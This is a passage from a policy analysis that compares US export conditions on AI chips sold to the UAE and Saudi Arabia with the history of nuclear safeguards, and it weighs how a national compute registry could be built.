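In the same text, the two governments promised to consult about transferring these checks to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was then less than a year old. No comparable clause has been made public for any Gulf chip licence.

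### Euratom's own inspectors

In Western Europe, the United States accepted the buyers' inspectors from the start. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had founded Euratom, a nuclear community with its own inspectorate. Under a 1958 agreement that critics called self-inspection, Euratom checked the material that the United States supplied, and the United States kept the right to verify that Euratom's system worked.

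The complaint resembles the one about an Emirati regulator inspecting G42, but it was weaker against Euratom, whose inspectors worked for six governments. Several of those governments had recently been at war with each other and had good reason to watch their neighbours' plants.

Euratom also provides the clearest example of an outside body displacing national accounting. Britain belonged to it for decades and left in January 2020. Hiroshima for Peace notes that the British nuclear regulator then planned to build up its ability to run domestic safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Euratom had been doing most of that work, so Britain had little reason to duplicate it. American inspection in Japan never covered enough material to displace Japan's own accounting.

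### The handover to the IAEA

The handover to the International Atomic Energy Agency came in 1963, under a three-way agreement with Japan and the United States ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, 1963). The Agency kept a list of the American items in Japan. Both governments reported the type, quantity, dates and recipient of each new shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The Agency sent them the updated list every three months.

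While an item was on the list, the Agency's inspectors checked it and the United States suspended its own inspection rights. Those rights would presumably have revived if the item had come off the list. By contrast, if the conditions on G42's licensed chips lapsed in July 2026, no other inspector took over.

The 1963 agreement also bound the exporter. Plutonium that Japan had made with American help stayed on the list after Japan shipped it to the United States. The Americans had to keep it under Agency safeguards or substitute an equal amount of other material.

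Other countries soon made similar arrangements. In the mid-1960s, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard that the United States and six other nations had amended their agreements the year before so that the Agency could take over inspections. Britain, which also sold nuclear goods to Japan, followed with its own transfer agreement (*The Texts of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement*, IAEA, 1968). International inspectors now worked in Japan, but what they could inspect there still depended on which country had sold it.

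### INFCIRC/153 and the state's own account

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, removed that limit. It requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept Agency safeguards. Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear states had opposed rules that bound only countries without nuclear weapons, according to the history in *Agreement Between The United States of America*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The United States later signed an agreement for Agency safeguards on its own territory.

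The Agency's model for the new agreements is INFCIRC/153, or *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). Its first paragraph covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up a system of accounting and control for this material. The Agency verifies the system's findings, partly through its own measurements. Paragraph 31 requires the Agency to make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work.

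Under the system required by paragraph 32, the state divides its nuclear sites into accounting areas. For each area, it measures what arrives, leaves and remains, takes physical inventories, and reports to the Agency. It also investigates when the receiver of a shipment finds a different quantity from the one the sender declared. Two other required tasks, estimating measurement errors and tracking unmeasured losses, would mostly be unnecessary for chips.

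This arrangement largely solves the problem of a state that audits itself, because the Agency tests the national account and foreign governments don't have to take it on trust. Paragraph 7 also gives the state a reason to keep reliable records. It requires the Agency to take into account how effective the national system is, so a state with reliable records has some hope of lighter inspection.

Japan's agreement on this model took effect in December 1977, nineteen years after the United States obtained its inspection rights. JAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* goes further than the model by describing a national system with its own inspectors and penalties. It also suspended the Agency's safeguards under earlier agreements, including those tied to particular suppliers.

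American conditions thus did not stop Japan from building a national accounting system, but it was the treaty that produced one covering all nuclear material. Once the treaty was in force, the United States helped other states comply with it. *International training course on nuclear materials accountability for safeguards purposes* records a 1980 course near Santa Fe, authorised by a US non-proliferation law, on designing and running national accounting systems. Hatcher (1984), in *International Training Course on Implementation of State Systems of Accounting*, documents another from 1983. BIS is not known to have offered the Gulf states anything similar for chips.

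### What the suppliers kept

The United States gave up routine inspection but kept its other conditions. A later US-Japan agreement (copy from NTI) notes that both countries belong to the NPT, but it still sets bilateral terms. The National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States has such agreements with 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan. These are called 123 agreements, after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs them.

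The Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group, lists nine conditions that the law requires. They include US consent before a country transfers, enriches or reprocesses material, and a US right to demand material back after a nuclear test or a breach of safeguards. The United States can give this consent in advance. It has done so for Japan's reprocessing of spent fuel, which it used to allow or refuse at its own discretion.

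To apply these conditions, a country has to know which of its material they cover. Suppliers call the duties "obligations" and refer to material by them, as in "US-obligated uranium". The 1963 list was an early version of this system. Once a plant mixes material from several suppliers, their atoms can't be told apart, so its accountants usually divide the obligations in proportion to each supplier's share. If fuel contains 60 kilograms of US-obligated uranium and 40 kilograms from a supplier with different terms, and the national account shows that it yielded 500 grams of plutonium, then 300 grams are US-obligated and 200 grams fall under the other supplier's terms.

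Each chip has a serial number, so its licence can be identified without the kind of proportional rule used for nuclear material. The model weights produced with the chips are harder to track. Nuclear obligations cover both the supplied fuel and the plutonium produced from it, whereas BIS has dropped its planned control on model weights.

The law also requires safeguards on American material to last forever, but an agreement based on INFCIRC/153 lasts only while the state belongs to the NPT. US agreements therefore require the two governments to arrange fallback safeguards if the Agency's checks lapse.

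The UAE accepted such a provision in its 2009 agreement with the United States. Its nuclear regulator also keeps a national account of the material at the Barakah power plant, which a South Korean company built with some American technology. Suppliers' conditions and national accounting therefore already operate together in the UAE.

### The Saudi agreement

The UAE also promised in 2009 never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Saudi Arabia has obtained looser terms in the agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026:

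| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Permanently renounced | Possible after a two-year joint study and US approval |
| Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access | Required | Not required |
| US consent to pass material on | Required | Required |
| Publication | Main text public | Main text public, two side letters classified |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Before Congress |

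According to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026), a report of 4 December, the agreement will take effect after 14 December unless both chambers of Congress vote to stop it. President Trump could veto such a vote. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) also expects it to take effect, but warns that the Democratic majorities elected in November could make it hard to carry out. Trump has said that Saudi Arabia must first normalise relations with Israel, but the agreement's text doesn't contain that condition.

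The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out, in place of the Additional Protocol. As the Arms Control Association reads it, inspectors could visit "covered sites", where cooperation with the United States takes place, at 24 hours' notice. Saudi Arabia would describe the buildings at those sites and report what it imports from the United States and where it keeps those imports. A plant built without American involvement would fall only under the kingdom's ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

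This extra layer is organized by supplier, as the 1963 list was, but it draws on a national account of all nuclear material. In Saudi Arabia that account is fairly new in practice, because the country only rescinded its small quantities protocol in 2024. The protocol exempts states with very little nuclear material from most reporting (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The Arms Control Association opposes the Saudi civilian nuclear deal because inspectors might have no right to visit undeclared sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, considers the inspection terms satisfactory, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican*. They disagree partly about what inspections are for. Checks at known sites can detect missing material, but not a secret plant whose material was never declared. A chip registry would have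 the same weakness if it covered only data centres that their operators had reported.

In its assessment of the deal, the US government states that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". The kingdom may therefore have no permit system like the UAE's to which it could add AI chips.

The UAE has looser terms than Saudi Arabia for chips. US terms for both chips and nuclear exports seem to depend little on how well the host state accounts for what it receives.

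### No treaty, no inspectorate and fewer suppliers

Japan's national system of nuclear accounting was backed by a treaty, but no treaty obliges the UAE or Saudi Arabia to count AI chips. Researchers have published drafts, but these are not binding.

The United States also had an international body that could take over its nuclear inspections. By 1961 the IAEA had rules for both safeguards and inspectors, two years before it took over inspections in Japan. For chips, BIS works for the exporting state and Nvidia's location tool belongs to the seller. In July 2026, BIS had no international inspectorate to which it could pass its UAE conditions.

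When suppliers compete, accounts that apply regardless of origin are useful to the buyer. Japan bought from both the United States and Britain, and a common inspectorate spared it from dealing with two sets of foreign officials. Saudi Arabia's approved reactor bidders in 2024 came from China, France, South Korea and Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. But competition can also weaken suppliers' conditions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the Saudi deal as a way to keep China and Russia out. The Arms Control Association replies that both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines also restrict what they should sell.

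Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm are all American, and Huawei is the main alternative. A Gulf state that buys almost only American chips gains less from an account that covers chips from every country. Such an account would become more useful if Huawei sold more there, though the US government might respond by withholding American chips.

In 1958 the United States agreed to plan for handing over its inspection rights, even though it dominated the supply of enriched uranium to its allies. It probably saw an advantage in a common system that would also cover other suppliers' customers. Whether it would see the same advantage for chips depends on whether it expects to keep its lead in them.

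### Short-lived chips and distant users

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards end only when the Agency finds that material has been used up, diluted beyond nuclear use or become practically irrecoverable. Data centres may replace AI chips after about five years. At that rate, if a handover took nineteen years, as Japan's did, the chips delivered to Abu Dhabi in 2026 and the next two generations would have been replaced before it was complete.

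Chips' short working life also makes it easier to start accounting for them. Nuclear accounting has to include old material because it stays dangerous for so long. A state that began recording every chip arrival today would have nearly all its working chips in its records within five years, without having to reconstruct old purchases.

A state accounting system for chips modeled on INFCIRC/153 would not record remote users. INFCIRC/153 also limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs and requires it to protect commercial secrets. A chip inspectorate under the same rule would have to decide whether that minimum includes the names of a cloud provider's customers.

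## Whether exporter conditions replace, hinder or help a national registry

A national compute registry would have eight jobs. BIS's conditions do some of these jobs, and they do more of them in Saudi Arabia, where buyers still need licences, than for the UAE's approved entities. The Gulf licences are secret, so the marks for licensed buyers are based partly on what BIS has required elsewhere.

| Function | Licensed buyers, such as Humain | Approved entities in the UAE | Reason |
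|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | In part | Not at all | A licence states a permitted quantity and may require inventories; approved entities have no ceiling and no known duty to report |
| Locate them | In part | Not at all | A licence names a destination, but the buyer can usually change address within the country without telling BIS; BIS lists no addresses for G42 and Core42 |
| Name the holders | In full, when BIS issues the licence | In part | A licence names the parties; the list of approved entities shows who may hold chips, not who does |
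| Identify the users | In part | In part | Exporters must ask how a data centre screens its customers, but mainly to find Chinese and other restricted owners |
| Inspect | In part | In part | US officials can visit, but no chip count at a G42 or Humain site is on public record |
| Cover chips of every origin | Not at all | Not at all | BIS has no file on a Huawei chip |
| Keep records over time | In part | In part | Exporters keep sales papers for five years, but these don't show later moves or scrapping |
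| Inform other states or the public | Not at all | Not at all | US law keeps licence files confidential |

Researchers proposed chip registries before the July 2026 rule, mostly as international bodies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance* summarises a report that suggests both an international AI chip registry and reporting of the computing used for training. *OHGOOD*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outlines an organisation that would record who owns AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip makers report their production, specifications and sales to an internationally coordinated body. A national registry in the UAE or Saudi Arabia would cover far fewer chips, but one government could set it up alone.

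Ownership records don't show how chips are used. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* notes that someone who owns many chips may use them for many small projects, and suggests that such owners register large training runs in advance, probably with the body that keeps the chip registry. As far as outsiders can tell, BIS requires nothing like this in the Gulf. The November 2026 rule depends on how much computing a restricted customer can access, regardless of what the customer trains, except that it exempts recommender systems.

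### The case for a single account in Washington

One argument that BIS's accounting makes a national registry unnecessary is that BIS can demand the manufacturers' delivery records. A Gulf regulator would have to ask the same companies for the same information, or rely on what the data centres told it.

BIS also has more power over the operators. The UAE's fines for poor record-keeping are small, while BIS can stop a company from getting the next generation of chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes concern in Washington about so much computing power in Gulf states with "ambivalent ties to the United States". People who share that concern would be unlikely to rely on a register kept by those states. That caution is reasonable, because any Emirati or Saudi regulator would be inspecting companies whose chairmen far outrank it.

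The gap left by chips of non-US origin may also be small in practice. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, has said that his country is "all-in on American tech" and is neither hedging nor diversifying, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). If nearly every chip in the country is American, an account of American chips covers nearly all of them, and a second register would add expense while largely repeating the same count.

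Cost is the weakest part of this case, because a second register would cost very little compared with the hardware. At ten seconds a chip, one person could count 50,000 chips in about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks. At $28,600 each, those chips cost $1.43 billion. The register would also need software, lawyers and inspectors, but it could use the operators' existing asset lists.

A more serious problem is that BIS can stop accounting for chips whenever US policy changes. In Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy argue that the July 2026 rule let G42 buy chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. They think the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, and that the UAE made no new security commitments in return.

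They also write that the old licences had limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE, and that this protection ended when the licences did. For a little over four months, the main limit was the headquarters rule, and it was disputed whether that rule covered renting. BIS then restored part of the protection with the November rule. Their claim that limits on remote access had gone predates that rule and is now out of date. Their point about visibility still holds, because the new rule requires screening by suppliers but not an inventory of chips in the UAE.

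BIS's independence also has limits. It doesn't answer to G42's chairman, but he bought a large stake in a company linked to the US president's family. No public evidence shows that the purchase affected BIS's decisions, but it gives a sceptical outsider some reason to want a second set of records, kept by people who answer to someone else.

Even a perfectly independent BIS would be counting for its own purpose, which is to find out whether chips or computing power are reaching China. The UAE also needs to know how much electricity its data centres will draw in 2028, how much computing it lost when Iran struck two of them, and who is training large models on its soil. An account designed to detect diversion would provide little information about any of these.

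### The case that the conditions get in the way

Washington's conditions may instead make a national registry less likely. Under a reporting condition, the company sends its figures to BIS, and no known rule gives the host regulator a copy. G42's voluntary tracking system seems to work the same way. In the remarks Combs reports, the US official Jacob Helberg spoke of transparency for American policymakers and didn't mention an Emirati regulator. Once a company has satisfied the government that controls its chip supply, it has little reason to volunteer the same data at home.

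A host regulator would need to know the American terms before it could copy them. In 2025 Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the Trump administration had not disclosed crucial details of the deals and might not have settled them. In late 2026 Hdeel Abdelhady, an export control lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that "we don't know what all of the considerations are" or how the various agreements between the two countries are linked.

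In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a Middle East Institute memo, Soliman (2026) asks the Commerce Department to publish its security and reporting requirements. He wants them to cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries, so that every trusted partner works to the same standard. His main reason is that chip makers and data-centre operators need certainty before they invest. But published terms would be just as useful to an Emirati official drafting a national rule, who would now have to work from the repealed Diffusion Rule and G42's press releases.

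The conditions also apply to specific companies, and the list of companies can change abruptly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, and it took effect on 10 July, four days before the Federal Register published it. According to BIS, the November rule lets the Commerce Secretary, after consultation, add countries to the group whose chip imports need licences because of the risk of diversion.

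Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for its new status for years, but earlier administrations refused because they feared leaks to China. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, a Reuters report, says the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes. Its place there therefore depends on Washington's opinion of it. Leber et al. think the decision could be vulnerable if relationships in the region shift or the leadership in Washington changes. They also expected scrutiny to grow if Congress changed hands in November 2026, which it did. Morrison Foerster describes predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip exports.

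A registry that took its categories from US rules would have needed rewriting at least twice in 2026. Officials in Abu Dhabi might sensibly wait until the rules stop changing, but that could take a long time.

Two papers make this argument more broadly. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) cites export controls as proof that outsiders can restrict a country's access to computing, and defines sovereignty partly as freedom from "excessive reliance on external actors". *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a country can overestimate its control if it judges its sovereignty by where its data is stored, because control also depends on who owns and supplies the hardware.

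*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a state can claim jurisdiction over activity on its territory and over its own companies abroad. Microsoft's data centre in Abu Dhabi therefore falls under Emirati law because of its location and under US law because of its owner. If G42 became a US company, both sets of laws would apply to its Emirati data centres too. The review also notes that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it, for example when the government doesn't know how many chips are inside.

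These papers show that the Gulf states depend on the United States, but not that US conditions prevent a registry. No operator is publicly known to have refused a Gulf regulator's request for chip records because of its US licence, and no known condition forbids a company from telling its own government what it owns. The UAE could already use its ordinary legislative power to require declarations from every data centre in its territory, including Microsoft's.

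US conditions didn't stop Japan from keeping national records, and they encouraged plans for such records in Malaysia. Britain, by contrast, left much of its nuclear accounting to Euratom. BIS does far less counting in the Gulf than Euratom did in Britain, so a national regulator would still have plenty to do.

US export conditions are therefore most likely to hinder a national registry by giving Gulf governments less reason to track the chips themselves, if they believe Washington is already doing so. This could explain the lack of a registry, but the governments may simply not have wanted one, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right. A leaked licence condition that barred disclosure to the host state would suggest a more direct hindrance.

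A registry also wouldn't end the dependence that writers on sovereignty describe. Even if the UAE knew the serial number of every chip in the country, it would still need American permission or goodwill to replace them.

### The case that the conditions lay the groundwork

US rules have already made Gulf operators do the tedious part of building a registry. To keep buying chips, an operator has to check who owns its customers, and BIS expects the operator's suppliers to keep records of those checks, as National Law Review explains. For an Emirati regulator starting from nothing, the hardest entry to fill in would be who uses the chips, but Core42 should already have much of that information on file.

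*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a "low-detail registry" in which the data-centre operator records whether each workload is training or running a model, which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. The paper calls customer-screening rules a step towards such a registry. A more demanding version would require the operator to keep everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector could then rerun part of the work and compare the results.

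US officials and Gulf companies say others could adopt the existing controls. Helberg said that G42's tracking plan "sets a pilot for a potential model". Soliman calls the November 2025 approvals a blueprint for the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia. Core42 has promised to keep its Regulated Technology Environment.

If it does, the UAE could begin a registry with a short order requiring one company to submit the asset list it already has. In Saudi Arabia, Humain's owner could ask Humain for its list.

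All this is still only potential. The model Helberg praised is a company's voluntary system, and he recommended it because it would reassure Washington. It covers only G42's clusters, so a national registry built from it would leave out Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle unless the UAE also passed a law covering them.

The screening records also serve a narrower purpose than a registry would. Core42 has to find out whether a customer is owned by a company in Shenzhen, for example, but it has less reason to record that an Emirati bank used 400 processors for a fraud-detection model in March. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that customer screening would help much in checking an international agreement, and concedes that an operator could probably falsify a low-detail registry without being caught.

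Still, this is the best supported of the three arguments. It requires only that the companies have useful records. Both their own business and the US rules make this likely, but the companies have no duty to pass the records on.

### If G42's status lapses in April 2027

Suppose G42 and Core42 remain Emirati companies, BIS gives no notice, and their approved status lapses on 6 April 2027. By then Core42 has received 50,000 Blackwell Ultra processors, 12,000 under licences before 10 July 2026 and 38,000 without licences afterwards. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible, since Leber and his co-authors write that only a "first batch" had reached G42 before the July rule. Core42 has scrapped 150 of the processors as faulty, leaving 49,850, and moved 2,000 to a new building. It also keeps 300 old Huawei chips in another hall.

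| Record | Who has it | What happens after 6 April 2027 | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence files for 12,000 processors | BIS | They stay on file, but the conditions probably ended in July 2026 | BIS, against the exporters' papers |
| Sales papers for the other 38,000 | Exporters | Exporters must keep them for five years | BIS, if it asks every exporter |
| Checks on customers | Core42, with copies or summaries at its suppliers | Suppliers need fresh answers before the next shipment | Suppliers, and BIS on request |
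| Asset list | Core42 | It continues as a business record | Anyone Core42 lets in |
| Tracking data from G42's pilot | G42, and perhaps US partners | G42 decides | Unknown |
| Location data from Nvidia's tool, if Core42 has to use it | Core42, Nvidia or both | It continues while Nvidia requires it | Nvidia, and the Commerce Department in an audit |
| Import declarations | UAE customs | They continue for every shipment | UAE customs, from the invoices |
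| New licence files | BIS | They begin with the next order | BIS |

The lapse wouldn't make the installed chips illegal. The licence requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within the country, so it wouldn't apply to a chip that stays in its rack under the same user. Core42 could go on running all 49,850 chips. It could sell some to Microsoft without a licence, because Microsoft would still be an approved entity, but it would need a licence to buy chips from Microsoft. This reading follows from the wording of the July rule, but BIS hasn't confirmed it.

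BIS would have trouble working out how many processors Core42 had, because the rule doesn't require a closing inventory. If BIS added the quantities shipped under its old licences to every exporter's sales figures, it would get 50,000. The 150 processors Core42 had disposed of would be indistinguishable from stolen ones until it produced the disposal papers. BIS would also miss the 300 Huawei chips and the move of 2,000 processors to the new building, because Core42 didn't need permission to move them.

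The Emirati authorities wouldn't be much better off. Customs would have declarations for all the shipments but no separate count of AI servers, and the permit office, EOCN, might have no permits on file for them. Only Core42 would have the complete list and know whether it was accurate.

BIS's position would improve in one respect, because G42 would have to apply for a licence before its next purchase and BIS could ask for a full inventory before granting the licence. G42 might provide the inventory within weeks. However, according to Legal 500, BIS now presumes that it will approve licences for buyers in the UAE, so BIS would have to be willing to delay an important partner's purchase over paperwork.

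EnterpriseAM notes that G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, both influential in Washington, and that the UAE has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A long delay would hurt American investors as well as Emirati ones.

The lapse would also affect only part of the country's computing, because the eight US companies would keep their approvals. If G42's share is close to the fifth in the reported draft of May 2025, BIS would again require licences, and could attach conditions to them, for only about one chip in five.

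The lapse would weaken the case that BIS's accounting can replace a national registry, because BIS would have to rebuild its list from other parties' documents. It would also give some support to the argument that exporter conditions hinder a registry, since Core42 would have gone through three sets of duties in under a year, none of which the UAE chose. But Core42 would have kept its asset list throughout. If the UAE had required a copy from the start, the lapse would have made little difference to what the UAE knew.

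### Turning conditions into national capacity

Five changes would bring the records closer to the host state. Sources propose or set precedents for some of them, but applying them to the Gulf chips is mostly inference.

| Change | Proposal or precedent | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the US requirements | Soliman proposes it | A Gulf regulator could then adopt the text |
| Copy reports to the host regulator | No public proposal for the Gulf; Malaysia's minister has urged Nvidia to name its buyers | The whole arrangement |
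| Use a common record format | *OHGOOD* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* design chip registers | One format for BIS, the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| Inspect jointly | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes on-site checks by an international body | Teams from BIS and the host regulator |
| Agree a handover clause | The 1958 nuclear agreement between the United States and Japan had one | Its use for chips |

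Publishing the export conditions would limit US discretion. BIS could no longer quietly give one buyer softer terms than another, and smugglers could read what inspectors look for. But suppliers would know what to build, Congress could judge whether the terms were adequate, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have a tested text to work from. Outsiders could also look up the controls that G42 calls a "gold standard", which they cannot do now.

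The easiest change would be to have companies copy the host regulator on their reports to BIS. Humain would send the Saudi regulator the same file it sends BIS. In the UAE, most new shipments no longer come with US conditions, so the Emirati government would have to impose the reporting duty itself. For older hardware, if the UAE's non-proliferation law does require companies to get EOCN's permission before sharing documents about listed goods, EOCN could grant permission on condition that it receives a copy.

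If the host government received a copy of the file, the United States would no longer be the only government with the figures, and American cloud companies would worry about Emirati officials reading their customer lists. Site locations are also sensitive, now that data centres are military targets. Limiting the copy to site codes and chip totals, with customers' names available only for an investigation, would reduce the concerns about customers and locations. BIS would also benefit, because the host could compare the file with its own import declarations, which BIS doesn't have.

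A common format matters because totals in "GB300 equivalents" can't be compared or audited. Each entry should have the serial number, the chip's type and TPP, the building, the holder, the dates of arrival and removal, and the reason for removal. Another field should give the legal basis for the import by naming the licence or approved entity, or recording that there was neither. An inspector in Core42's hall could then see which duties apply to each server.

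*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts the definition of a qualifying chip first, and the Gulf states would have to do the same. The US threshold of 4,800 TPP would be the easiest choice, and it applies equally well to Huawei chips.

If customers had the same identifier everywhere, officials could also add up their rentals. For the Shenzhen company that splits its rentals among Core42, Microsoft and Humain, a UAE register would show 24 million TPP, and exchanging data with Saudi Arabia would bring the total to 36 million. That isn't a violation if the sites are unlinked, but officials could ask what the computing power was for. The operators would have to pay to convert their files and rewrite some confidentiality clauses.

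Joint inspections would combine the host government's right to enter any building in the country, which BIS lacks, with BIS's ability to get the maker's list of deliveries and returns, which the host lacks. If 200 of Core42's 50,000 processors were missing, inspectors checking a random sample of 750 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The check would take about two hours at ten seconds per processor.

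*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further, with a draft treaty that provides for continuous on-site verification of how chips are used. According to the treaty's notes, governments already monitor many private facilities this way, and inspectors outside a building can learn something from its power use, heat and network traffic. A first count in Abu Dhabi would need only a visit and a list of serial numbers.

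The United States would gain access that didn't depend on a licence, but the host's officials might warn the operator of a visit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for surprise audits, and BIS could approximate these by choosing the sample on the morning of the visit. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would have to let foreign officials into some of their most sensitive buildings, but their figures would be more credible abroad because someone outside the ruling families would have checked them.

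A handover clause would settle what happens when US conditions end. The two governments would have to put it in an agreement rather than a licence condition, because licence conditions may lapse with the licence requirement. BIS would suspend its separate reporting demands as long as the host regulator kept a complete register and let BIS test a sample. If the regulator stopped keeping the register or a sample failed the test, those demands would take effect again, as the American inspection rights in Japan presumably would have.

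BIS would give up some direct control and save staff time. The host state would get an arrangement that didn't depend on who was on a US government list, but it would take on an international obligation it has so far avoided. No equivalent of the IAEA exists to replace the American side, so BIS would have to keep its right to sample for the foreseeable future, much as the United States kept a right to verify Euratom's system. If such a clause had been in force on 10 July 2026, G42 would have sent any inventories it was filing with BIS to an Emirati regulator, whereas without one those filings may have stopped that day.
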